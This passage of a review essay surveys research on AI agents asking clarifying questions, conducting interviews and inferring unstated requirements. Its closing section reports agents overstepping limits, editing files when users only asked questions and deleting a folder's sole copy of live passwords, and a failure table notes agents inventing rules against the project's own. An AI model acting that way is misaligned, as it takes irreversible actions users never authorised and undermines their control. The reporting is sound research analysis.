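A question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by turning off the agent's ability to ask and controlling when it received missing information. They counted how many actions each model took on a task with complete instructions, then removed a detail and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The message supplying it might say that the user should have mentioned wanting one file format and not another.

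The table gives the share of cases solved in at least one of three attempts. The tool tasks take 6 to 20 actions, and the programming tasks take up to 121:

| Task and missing information | Complete from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
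| Programming, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Programming, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Programming, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

In the tool tasks, a goal supplied 10% of the way through was almost as useful as one supplied at the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. Early answers were also better in the programming tasks, though late ones still helped a good deal, probably because an agent can go back and edit code.

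Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their programming results contradict this. The main support for the claim is the fall from 33% to 25% for missing inputs in the tool tasks, which is only about two cases out of 28. Their third set of tasks, office work at a simulated company, was so hard that agents solved at most 29% of cases even with complete instructions, and the timing of the answer made no clear difference.

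These results may be compatible with those of Trinh and colleagues, even though their agent had to start work before it could find most of the gaps. The gaps that take exploration to find are often about data, while the answers that lose value fastest are about goals, so an agent could confirm the goal almost immediately and ask about details as it finds them. A booking agent should know which conference the traveller means before it searches for trains, but it can wait to ask about a seven-minute connection until it finds one.

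Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which the agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but all of these tasks had missing information, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too much. Their conclusion that the models ask too late about goals is also uncertain, because it relies on the sharp decline in the short tool tasks. They observed when the models chose to ask in office tasks, where an early answer about the goal was no better than a late one.

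### Committing before the task is clear

An agent that asks a question or two may still start work too soon. Dai and colleagues studied this by separating the job of working out what the user wants from the job of doing it. A simulated user starts with a wish such as "I need something to keep him busy" when the actual task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns and decides when it has enough information to begin. After each turn, the researchers have the model rank 15 possible tasks, one of which is right, in a separate conversation. This measures how well the model has identified the task so far without showing it the options in the main conversation.

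The averages of 22% to 32% mentioned earlier are for these very vague requests, where random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The average was lowest in shopping and highest in command-line tasks. The GPT-5.4 models committed after 1.2 to 2.4 turns on average, the Claude and Gemini models after about four to six, and the Qwen3.5 models after six to nine. These differences were similar across all three kinds of work.

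Waiting longer to commit did not by itself make a model accurate. In shopping, the smallest Qwen3.5 model took far more turns than GPT-5.4 but was right only 16% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4. Early commitment may also depend on the situation, since GPT-5.4 continued for about 12 turns when real people described products they had already bought.

The 48% that people achieved in the assistant's role comes from an easier version of the test, which covered only shopping and had simulated users begin with more concrete requests. The best model there, GLM-5.1, was right 37% of the time, and the median model about 25%. When the models read people's conversations, their median rose to 49.5%. People had therefore asked more useful questions, and the models could have identified the product if they had asked similar ones.

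This comparison used only five products and 50 human sessions, and the models' results depended heavily on the product. Most models nearly always identified the dog treats and never identified the travel mug. People were exactly right more often than the models, but they scored lower than all 14 on a measure that gives credit for ranking the right product near the top and subtracts a little for each turn. When people were wrong, they tended to rank the right product far down the list.

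### Giving the decision its own step

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tried to improve an agent's judgement about when to ask by separating that decision from the rest of the work. One agent looked for missing information while another wrote the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents solved 69.4% of software problems from which details had been removed, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. They asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

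The method still relies on a model's judgement of what is missing. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, criticises it for often overlooking necessary questions. CONTRA's method first searches widely for possible questions, then filters out those that wouldn't matter. With a limit of five questions, it had the best combination of precision and recall among the methods compared, in tests with GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini.

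*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates an agent's confidence in its next action from its uncertainty about the request. An agent told to "put a mug somewhere" may be confident about how to pick up the mug but uncertain where to put it. A single measure of confidence could hide that uncertainty. In tests that removed details from shopping requests and household instructions, separating the two helped agents recognise when to ask.

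### Simulated users and real ones

Most of the simulated users in these experiments were ideal. Trinh and colleagues' simulated human returned the exact missing value. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated user had the full report and even the names of the files that needed changing, and they admit it may be more cooperative than real people. Tests like these probably exaggerate how much a question achieves, since a real principal may misunderstand it, give half an answer or not know the answer.

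Dai and colleagues checked their simulated user against 75 real people, each of whom had a past purchase in mind. Three assistants identified the product 41% of the time with real users and 42% with simulated ones. This is reassuring, but the real users already knew exactly what they wanted, so the match can't show that the simulation works for someone with only a vague idea. The researchers designed the simulated user to reveal its intent gradually, and when they removed that feature, all three assistants scored higher and finished in fewer turns. A simulated user that reveals too much therefore makes an assistant look better at asking questions than it is.

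Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, gave their simulated users limited patience. Each question used up some of it, and a rejected proposal used up more. When too little was left, the agent had to act on what it knew. The users could also change their goals without saying so. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent's model, a simple instruction to ask raised success in online shopping only from 52.5% to 54.8%, and one published questioning method did worse than not asking. In retail customer service, the same instruction raised success from 49.9% to 67.6%. Asking can be well worth the patience it uses up, but the benefit varies greatly with the kind of task.

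The researchers also gave the users five decision-making styles: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous. These affected how much users disclosed, how patient they were and how readily they changed their minds. The same agent performed differently with different styles, so its score partly depends on which style the researchers chose. Their main results all come from the rational style, which may not be typical of the people an agent works for.

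Records of real use avoid this problem but have others. Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent over ten weeks. In 23.7% of the sessions on which two judges agreed, there was some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they intended. These sessions involved more tool calls and received lower ratings. However, the researchers don't report how often the agent asked a question, or how many mismatches a question would have prevented.

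Coding agents already have ways to ask users questions. Trinh and colleagues mention that Claude Code has a tool for this and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. Anthropic's constitution warns against needless questions on simple tasks. This is reasonable when someone only wants a file renamed, but an agent that applied the warning too broadly would ask too few questions on longer jobs, where a wrong guess wastes much more work.

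## How well AI models conduct interviews

A coding agent starts with a task, even if the request leaves out many of the details. A salon owner who thinks software might help with appointments can specify much less, and may need an interviewer to lead the conversation for half an hour. An AI interviewer has to choose the topics as well as the questions, and decide when it has enough information.

### Interviewing people in a role

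Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, built a chatbot that interviews customers about new software, and compared two prompts for GPT-4o. The three-sentence short prompt instructed the model to "bombard" the customer with questions about the business and the project, but only one at a time, or two on the same topic. An earlier version without the instruction to ask questions had behaved like an assistant and waited for requests. The long prompt added a five-step guide drawn from research on requirements interviews, with advice such as asking the customer to imagine the program's first page and describe how they would use it.

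Korn and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on recordings of interviews by students, but it did worse than GPT-4o with either prompt. It strayed from the interview's purpose and once switched to another language. Training on the ten best interviews worked better than training on all 50, so the model was probably copying the students' weaknesses.

The test consisted of 33 interviews with people, mostly computer science students, who played the owner of a hair and nail salon or a ski business. Each first read a description of the role, which contained 8 requirements for the salon or 12 for the ski business. With the short prompt, the chatbot recovered 61% of the requirements in full and another 13% in part. The long prompt did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

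The researchers judged recovery only from the summary of each interview, so they may have missed requirements that came up in conversation. But the participants had just read every requirement and only had to repeat it, whereas a real salon owner might never think to mention some of them. The researchers also didn't have humans interview people with the same descriptions. Students' average recovery in the Madrid experiments ranged from 25% to 85%, so 74% is hard to interpret without that comparison.

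Korn and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that the chatbot had made each of a list of common interviewing mistakes, then compared the ratings with those from an earlier study of 18 interviews by trained students. The chatbot and the students made mistakes to a similar extent. The chatbot was better at asking about priorities and ending with a summary, especially with the long prompt, which told it to summarise.

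These results don't show how the chatbot compares with professional analysts. The list of mistakes also came from research on people, so it left out some of the chatbot's faults. During development, the chatbot often asked several questions at once, which the list didn't cover. In the test, it gave one customer an unfounded price estimate and asked another for an email address.

About 60% of the chatbot's questions with the short prompt, and 43% with the long one, either followed up on the customer's situation or introduced a new idea, such as a loyalty scheme. New ideas can remind a customer of something they had left out, but they can also introduce requirements that didn't come from the customer. One participant wasn't sure how a booking should work and asked the chatbot for help, so it wrote out the steps itself. If a real owner agreed to such steps just to move on, the summary would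 list them as requirements, and a developer could not tell that the chatbot had invented them.

### Follow-up questions

Interviewers depend heavily on follow-up questions, which they have to think of while listening. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, tested whether GPT-4o could write them as well as people. Four trained interviewers with industry experience conducted 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. The researchers picked 20 of the interviewers' questions, gave GPT-4o the conversation leading up to each one, and had it write its own. One group of 64 people rated the interviewers' questions from 1 to 6, and another group of 64 rated GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's questions averaged 0.2 points higher on relevance, clarity and how informative an answer they would encourage, but none of these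 differences was significant.

For a later experiment, Shen and colleagues collected 14 common mistakes from earlier research, such as using jargon or accepting an unclear answer. When an interviewer made one of these mistakes, GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote a replacement question meant to avoid it. Raters preferred GPT-4o's question in 87 of 128 pairs and rated its questions more relevant, clearer and more informative.

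GPT-4o may have improved because it knew which mistake to avoid, but the human questions it was compared with had also changed. In the first experiment, interviewers had asked them during a live conversation, whereas in the later one, a single analyst who had not been at the interviews wrote them all afterwards. The later experiment also lacked the obvious comparison, in which GPT-4o would write questions for the same cases without knowing the mistake.

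Avoiding all 14 mistakes at once is also harder than avoiding one. When GPT-4o tried, only one of its 30 questions succeeded, by the model's own assessment. Some of the standards may be too much to expect of a single question. For example, the analyst judged that all 30 interview questions in the sample failed to consider alternatives.

No interviewee answered any of GPT-4o's questions, so the raters could only guess how informative the answers would have been. In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026) used AI-written questions in live interviews, with a person still in charge. Their software wrote the interviewer's script, marked topics as covered and suggested three follow-up questions on request. People without interview training conducted 21 interviews with the software, and people with brief training conducted another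 22 without it.

Interviewers with AI help covered fewer topics, 9.6 on average compared with 14.5, but asked roughly three times as many follow-up questions on each. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the skipped topics mattered. The study also can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the training.

### What models fail to ask about

*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI interviewers on 101 website projects, with a language model playing the customer. The researchers removed an average of six requirements from each project's full description. These concerned how people would use the site (interaction), what it would show (content) or how it would look (style). The simulated customer ran on GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 (the paper gives both). The customer revealed a hidden requirement only when a question was relevant to it, and otherwise said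 politely that it didn't care.

The best of seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the hidden requirements. It found nearly half of those for interaction and content but only 1% of those for style, and no other model did better on style. GPT-5.2 used almost all of the 20 turns it was allowed and found 13% of the requirements, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns and found 8%. All these models are now about a year old.

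The overall scores are hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. About half of Claude Opus 4.5's exploratory questions reportedly uncovered a hidden requirement. At six questions per interview, that would be about three of the average six requirements, far more than 8%. The finding that models neglect style is more convincing, because it holds for every model and is easily explained by how rarely they asked about style.

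Jin and colleagues checked the simulated customer by comparing its replies with those of "real users" in 33 interviews, and the two mostly agreed on when to reveal a requirement. But 15 of these interviews were about a salon and 18 about a ski resort, exactly as in the LLMREI study, so the real users were apparently students playing a role. The check therefore doesn't show that the simulation resembles an actual business owner.

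A few months later, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, proposed a remedy called OntoAgent. It gives the model a structured record of what an experienced analyst would think to ask about. The record is a tree with interaction, content and style at the top. Under interaction there might be a branch for search, and under search there might be details such as filters and sorting rules. OntoAgent uses the tree as follows:

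1. It scores the branches by how relevant they are to the customer's opening request.
2. It picks the most promising detail that it hasn't yet explored and writes a question to suit the conversation.
3. If the customer rejects a whole subject, such as logging in, it drops the remaining questions about that subject.
4. If several questions under one heading uncover nothing, it asks whether the customer has any other needs there. If not, it closes the heading.
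5. After each reply, it ranks the remaining details again and returns to step 2.

The researchers tested OntoAgent with the same simulated customer and compared it with the two LLMREI prompts and a version of Shen and colleagues' method:

| Interviewer | All hidden requirements found | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a basic prompt | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
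| LLMREI, long prompt | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% |
| LLMREI, short prompt | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| Model told which mistakes to avoid | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

Nearly all of OntoAgent's advantage over the next best method came from finding requirements about style. The top of its tree has the same three headings that the test uses to classify hidden requirements, so the tree directed it to ask about style, which the other interviewers mostly ignored. Telling another interviewer to ask about the site's appearance might have produced much of the gain. The comparison doesn't test this, so it can't show how much the rest of the tree contributed.

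Also, the "experience" in the record came from written descriptions of other websites, not from interviews. A language model used those descriptions to build the lower levels of the tree. The result is a long checklist that adapts to the conversation but is unlikely to help with an unusual need that doesn't appear in descriptions of other projects.

The same short LLMREI prompt recovered 74% of requirements from students but only 39% from the simulated customer. The models and projects differed, and the 74% includes partially recovered requirements. The students could also volunteer details, which the simulated customer was designed not to do. Simulated interviews may therefore underestimate how much a talkative customer would reveal. Jin and colleagues had six students play the salon and ski roles, and the students rated OntoAgent above the other methods for effectiveness, efficiency and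 adaptability. The ratings suggest it was pleasant to talk to, but these students also had their requirements in front of them.

### Interviewing people about their own lives

When interviewees play a role, researchers can check the interview against a list of requirements they wrote for that role. No such list exists for people speaking for themselves, so studies outside software have mostly measured how much people say, how detailed and relevant their answers are, and whether they liked the interview.

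Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, ran a randomised comparison with 41 university students. In typed conversations, the students described one occasion when they had asked for help with their studies and one when they had needed help but not asked. Either a small open model with 7 billion parameters or one of two trained but non-expert people conducted the interview. The human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, and the students knew which kind they had:

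| | AI-led (20 interviews) | Human-led (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Average characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped any questions | 5 | 0 |

The AI collected 65% more text, largely because it was faster. It took about 3 seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read each answer and type the next question. In a spoken interview, human interviewers would lose much less time and could use tone of voice and build rapport. Guven and colleagues also point out that the number of questions depended partly on a limit they had set, which seven of the AI-led interviews reached.

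The differences in specificity and in the length of individual answers were not statistically significant. But with so few students, human interviewers could still have had an advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity, which would matter on a five-point scale. The skipped questions may mean that students found the AI's questions repetitive, or just that they felt less awkward refusing a machine. On the opening day, the AI repeated questions and once produced long passages of irrelevant text, so the researchers discarded four interviews and revised the system.

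The nearly perfect relevance scores are less impressive than they look because they measure whether an answer fits the question, and a student can give a relevant answer to a question that wasn't worth asking. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), which analyzed 343 transcripts from 14 studies, found that the best predictor of a response's quality was its relevance to one of the study's main research questions. The equivalent for a principal would be whether an answer changes what the finished work should be, which a longer answer doesn't necessarily do.

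Larger studies have found that people like being interviewed by AI. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) presents a free platform for AI-led research interviews. Most of the study's nearly 1,000 participants enjoyed the conversation and preferred it to writing in a text box, according to Times Higher Education's *AI chatbot can conduct research interviews on unprecedented scale*. Sociology PhD students who read the transcripts judged them broadly comparable to interviews by human experts. But a transcript contains only what the person said, so even a skilled reader may not notice that something important is missing.

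Anthropic (2025) used its Claude model to interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 from creative work and 125 from science. Some disclosed things they hid from colleagues. For example, a fact-checker told nobody at work about using AI, and an artist admitted that AI supplied about 60% of the ideas in their work. The study had no human interviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether people were franker with an AI.

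Afterwards, 97% of participants said that the interview had captured their thoughts well. Yet their accounts didn't match Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as working with them and 35% as doing tasks for them, while the usage records were split almost evenly, at 47% and 49%. The records came from different people, some of whom may have reworked Claude's output after the conversation ended, so the gap doesn't prove that participants were wrong about themselves. But the satisfaction scores don't show that their accounts were accurate, because people who misdescribe their own habits may still feel that an interviewer has understood them. The GATE experiment tested models more strictly, by checking whether they could use people's answers to predict their later decisions.

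In December 2025, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries (*What 81,000 people want from AI*). People talked about bereavement, homelessness and living through shelling in Ukraine. The interviewer asked what they would want from AI if they had a magic wand, then what that would make possible for them. Many began with productivity at work, but when asked about the hope behind it, they said they wanted more time with family or for themselves.

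An agent asked to automate someone's email could use this information. If the person wants free evenings, the agent might hold messages until morning instead of helping them reply faster. Anthropic treats the later answer as what people actually wanted, but a question about deeper hopes invites an answer about family, and some people may simply have wanted to get through their email. An interviewer could find out by asking them to choose between, for example, faster replies and fewer messages after six o'clock.

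### Recording what experts know

An AI interviewer could also question experts about how they work, as knowledge engineers once did. It could interview hundreds of people at once, without a knowledge engineer present for each interview. But participants in these large studies mostly described opinions and experiences, which are easier to report than the details of a skill.

A microbiologist in Anthropic's first study gave an example of the difficulty. One strain of bacteria required certain steps when the cells reached particular colours. People had to see the differences in colour to understand them, and seldom wrote the instructions down. A text interview can establish that the colours matter and which steps depend on them, and somebody can then photograph the cells. Another scientist would have to try growing the strain from this record to find out whether it is complete.

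## Working out unstated requirements from records and behaviour

Even a good interviewer can't get an answer from someone who doesn't know it. In the payment example from Liu and colleagues, the shop owner doesn't know that retrying a timed-out payment would usually charge the customer twice, so the agent has to learn this from the request logs.

An agent that builds the module exactly as requested will discover the double charges only after customers complain. An agent that reads the logs first can make the module check for an earlier charge before retrying. To do this, it needs one fact from the logs and the safe assumption that the owner wants to charge for each order once.

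Agents seem to have many chances to infer unstated requirements. In Liu and colleagues' sample of real coding sessions, annotators judged that agents could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later. The sessions were long, averaging about 17 user messages, and the annotators counted a requirement as inferable if evidence for it had appeared at any point before the user mentioned it. This evidence included error messages and the results of the agent's own work, so the agent could not have known all of these requirements at the start. The annotators also knew what the user had gone on to request, which makes a clue easier to spot.

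### Testing whether agents use the evidence

Trinh and colleagues excluded from HiL-Bench any gap that an agent could fill by searching. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, TiGanEval, by contrast, an agent can work out every missing requirement from the project's code, its records or experiments.

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that a program can check. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. A language model plays the project's owner and knows only what the owner would know. If the agent asks about anything else, the owner says "I do not know" and tells it to find out from the project. When the agent submits work that fails, the owner describes a consequence, such as a customer paying twice. The agent can submit up to four times.

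Liu and colleagues tested each model in three conditions:

- **Literal:** The agent gets the incomplete instruction and must do what the owner asks without inferring anything more.
- **Partial:** The agent gets the same instruction, but its prompt describes the owner's messages as evidence and tells it to investigate the project.
- **Full:** The agent gets the same prompt as in the partial condition, with an instruction that states all five requirements.

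The table shows how often the eight frontier models met all five requirements:

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four submissions | Full, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
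| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

The drop of 53 to 67 percentage points between the full and partial instructions makes the models look worse than they were, because missing one requirement out of five counts as failure. The average share of requirements they met fell by 23 to 43 points. The study also has no results for human engineers, so it can't show how many of these requirements a good engineer would have noticed.

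Feedback helped, but the models often failed to work out the general rule behind a complaint. They fixed 45% of the reported problems by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. The other 40% were still unfixed at that point, although the models met 84% of those requirements when the instruction stated them.

In one task, an owner called Marek wants a nightly check that compares the settings of running services with the approved ones and gives the duty operator a list of differences each morning. He says that settings reported in a different order shouldn't count as changes. He doesn't say that a problem lasting several nights should keep a single entry, but records of past runs suggest it, because their entries have permanent numbers and dates of first detection.

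GPT-5.6 Luna's first version met only the requirement Marek had stated. When he complained about duplicate entries, Luna went back to the records and adopted the project's own way of identifying a problem. This also fixed the handling of problems that went away and came back, which he had never mentioned. After two more complaints, Luna had met all five requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol's first version met two of the five, and its later versions never met more. Sol removed the symptom Marek had reported, but another symptom of the same fault appeared, and Sol then submitted unchanged work twice.

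Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts in the partial condition and gave each one a main cause:

| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent made up a rule and defended it against the one the project defines | 25 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action or running out of space for text | 24 |
| The agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it | 21 |
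| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the question | 5 |
| The agent broke something that had worked | 4 |

Most of the breakdowns came from small models that are not in the results above. In the other failures, the agent rarely lacked the evidence. In 21 attempts it had produced the evidence itself.

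Giving the agent a separate planning stage did not help. Liu and colleagues had three models investigate the project without being able to edit it and write a plan, which they then carried out. The success rate stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These drops were only two or three tasks, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek also met noticeably fewer requirements overall. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then followed an incomplete plan. The owner never reviewed the plan, so the experiment doesn't show whether a review would have caught the omissions. An owner who didn't know about a requirement might not have noticed that the plan left it out.

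After four submissions, the frontier models had reached 87% of their full-instruction score on software tasks but only 57% on research tasks. Software that breaks a rule often produces a visible error when run, whereas an experiment without a proper control runs without one. Agents in AM-Bench had the same trouble with unstated constraints, which they could break and still finish the task.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with unstated constraints, such as accessibility needs and privacy boundaries, that an agent could discover by exploring. The best model passed on 48.3% of the requests.

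### Inferring goals from a plan

Records can supply facts that the principal lacks, but not always the principal's goals. An agent may infer some of those goals from what the principal does or expects to happen. Suppose someone tells a bank's chatbot to pay their rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from their current account, leaving them overdrawn. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) use this example in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* to argue that an agent that knew the plan the person had in mind could have worked out the rest of the goal.

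They tested the idea on planning puzzles. In one kind, a robot stacks blocks. The person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's grip, but the robot knows only the first of these goals. The person is also wrong about parts of the starting position. A language model receives the robot's goals, both views of the starting position, and the steps the person expects the robot to take, and must list everything the person wants.

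The plan narrows down what the person wants, because all of their goals must be true at the end of it, but other things will be true then too. A block may finish on the table because the person wanted it there or because it was in the way. Asking the person can help distinguish the two. In a puzzle about planetary rovers, for example, one model generated a question about whether the person wanted a photograph of a particular target, since the plan included calibrating for it.

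Sikes and Sreedharan first had the models answer directly, then had them write questions for another model that knew the true goals and answer again with its replies. These are the shares of puzzles in which each model listed exactly the right goals, using the same wording for the final request:

| Puzzle | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
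|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Serving snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

With another wording, Gemma improved from 11% to 47% on the blocks. After asking questions, it found more hidden goals in all five kinds of puzzle, but it also added more goals that the person didn't have. The share of its answers with added goals rose from 17% to 33%, which cancelled out much of the benefit. Qwen's share rose from 11% to 36%, and it found fewer hidden goals in four of the five kinds of puzzle.

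This was partly due to the replies. The model playing the person sometimes listed all the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes added false information. A program had also chosen at random which goals to hide, so general knowledge of what people want didn't help much. An agent should find it easier to guess, for example, that someone paying rent doesn't want to be overdrawn. None of the models asked anything unless told to, but the first prompt had requested an immediate answer, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave in conversation.

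### Why behaviour alone can't reveal goals

The people in these puzzles had false beliefs but planned sensibly given those beliefs. Real people also choose badly, and then the same behaviour can fit opposite goals. Suppose a traveller always books the cheapest train:

1. The traveller wants to save money and always chooses well.
2. The traveller wants to waste money and always chooses badly.

Both explanations predict every booking the traveller will ever make, so watching more bookings can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is a general problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each outcome to that person, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour π. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which does with R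 what p would do with −R. Then:

p(R) = π

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Any goal is consistent with any behaviour if we assume nothing about how a person turns goals into actions. The traveller might book cheap trains out of habit, without wanting anything.

Preferring the simplest explanation of the traveller does not rule out the second one, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. The "pure habit" explanation is also close to the simplest possible, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

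They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than these, because it would have to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, and weaker than the rest of the argument. A very complicated explanation can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be complicated and still be the simplest account of what physicists observe. But even if the explanation most people would accept is among the simplest, its opposite is almost as simple.

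People still routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which choices are reasonable. They argue that an AI needs these *normative assumptions* too, because it can't learn them from observation alone. A language model probably picks up many of them from human writing, which would explain why it would never seriously consider that the traveller wants to waste money. It may be less reliable where people's assumptions differ. For example, someone who keeps booking the 6 a.m. train and missing it might overestimate their ability to get up early, or might actually want to travel later.

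Asking the person helps in practice, but an answer is also behaviour, so the agent still has to assume something about how answers relate to wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Assistance games need a similar assumption about how the human's actions depend on the goal.

Economists have a related problem when they infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such inference is impossible without further restrictions, but that experiments in changed conditions can help. Someone who takes the 8.15 every day might like that particular train or might just want to arrive by ten. If the railway cancels the 8.15, their next choice will help show which. This works only if they choose sensibly in pursuit of what they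 want. A person who always did the opposite of what they wanted would produce misleading evidence in the new conditions too.

Another approach is to learn how people err from cases where their goals are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the true goal, much as the soybean program learned from plants that experts had already diagnosed. In simulated robot tasks, the model inferred goals about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor. But somebody has to know the goals in the training examples, and the people the model is later used on must err in the same ways as the people in those examples.

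Schwarzer and colleagues summarise later research showing that a mistaken model of human behaviour almost always leads to a wrong account of the person's goals, and that in some settings a tiny mistake in the model can produce an enormous error in that account. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often. An agent that relies on it can still find the best action if the person picks that action more often than any other, but the assumption fails for someone who makes the same mistake most of the time.

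### When to act on an inference and when to check it

Checking every inference with the principal would often be pointless. The shop owner can't confirm that timed-out payments went through, and doesn't need to be asked whether customers should pay twice. Waiting for the owner to notice the problem would be worse, because by then customers would have lost money. An agent that always waited for confirmation would also leave people to write many of the follow-up messages that Liu and colleagues found in real sessions.

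But agents also infer wishes that people don't have. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue them in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why the agent had chosen to handle failures a certain way and whether this would create duplicate tasks. Kimi K3 agreed that it would, then edited three files. Some of the counted edits were less serious. A person who checked ten sessions disagreed with the automatic judge about three, all of which involved changes only to comments or documents.

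A wrong guess about what a user wants can do serious damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding tools to tidy a folder that contained rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of a company's live passwords. Three of the four deleted the file. Across 500 scenarios, agents exceeded what the user had authorised in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three of the tools. With OpenHands, which asks before continuing, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. The tools differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

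Claude Code never overstepped in a set of scenarios where the request spelled out what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed that statement. The scenarios all contained traps, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

The agents in these two studies and the agent in the payment example all go beyond the literal request, but they infer different kinds of things. The payment agent works out what the requested module must do, while the agents that edited files or deleted passwords inferred that the user would want something nobody had requested. An agent has a much stronger case for acting on its inference when the action stays within the requested job and the principal can easily undo the result. It should check with the principal when the inference would extend the job, when a mistake would be hard to reverse, or when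 reasonable principals might want different things.

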